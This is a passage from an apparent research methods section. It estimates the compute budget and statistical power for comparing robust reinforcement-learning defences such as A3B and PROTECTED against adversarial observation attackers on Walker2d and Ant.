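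Each group of attackers should include PA-AD, SA-RL and Robust SARSA. If every attacker needed as much compute as PA-AD, the most demanding of the three, the 1,320 attackers would take about 950 CPU-hours. If attacking a whole policy set takes twice as long, because the attacker first has to find out which policy currently does best, the total rises to about 1,350 CPU-hours. Andam and colleagues used a similar amount, 1,382 CPU-hours, on one frozen method with far fewer agents.

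Testing takes less time than training. Each method needs about 168,000 test episodes, or at most 168 million steps. Andam and colleagues' plain PPO agent collected 2 million steps in about a quarter of an hour, so the episodes would take about 21 hours at that speed, plus the time to compute the attacks. Training the 50 policies of the frozen defence would take about 120 hours at the speed Andam and colleagues report for RADIAL.

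The frozen scores show how the two methods compare when they first encounter an attacker, and the scores for different values of T show how they compare when both can adapt. The last step gives a first indication of what a reactive attacker could do. Researchers should treat each trained agent as one observation throughout, however many episodes or simulated series it contributes.

With ten agents per method and a standard deviation of 400 points between agents, the difference between two methods has a standard error of about 180 points. The protocol could then reliably detect a gap of 500 points or more. On Walker2d under PA-AD, Belaire and colleagues' A3B leads the version of PROTECTED without adaptation by 451 points, which is close to that limit. On Ant the lead is only 102 points, and reducing the standard error to 50 points would take about 130 trained agents per method.
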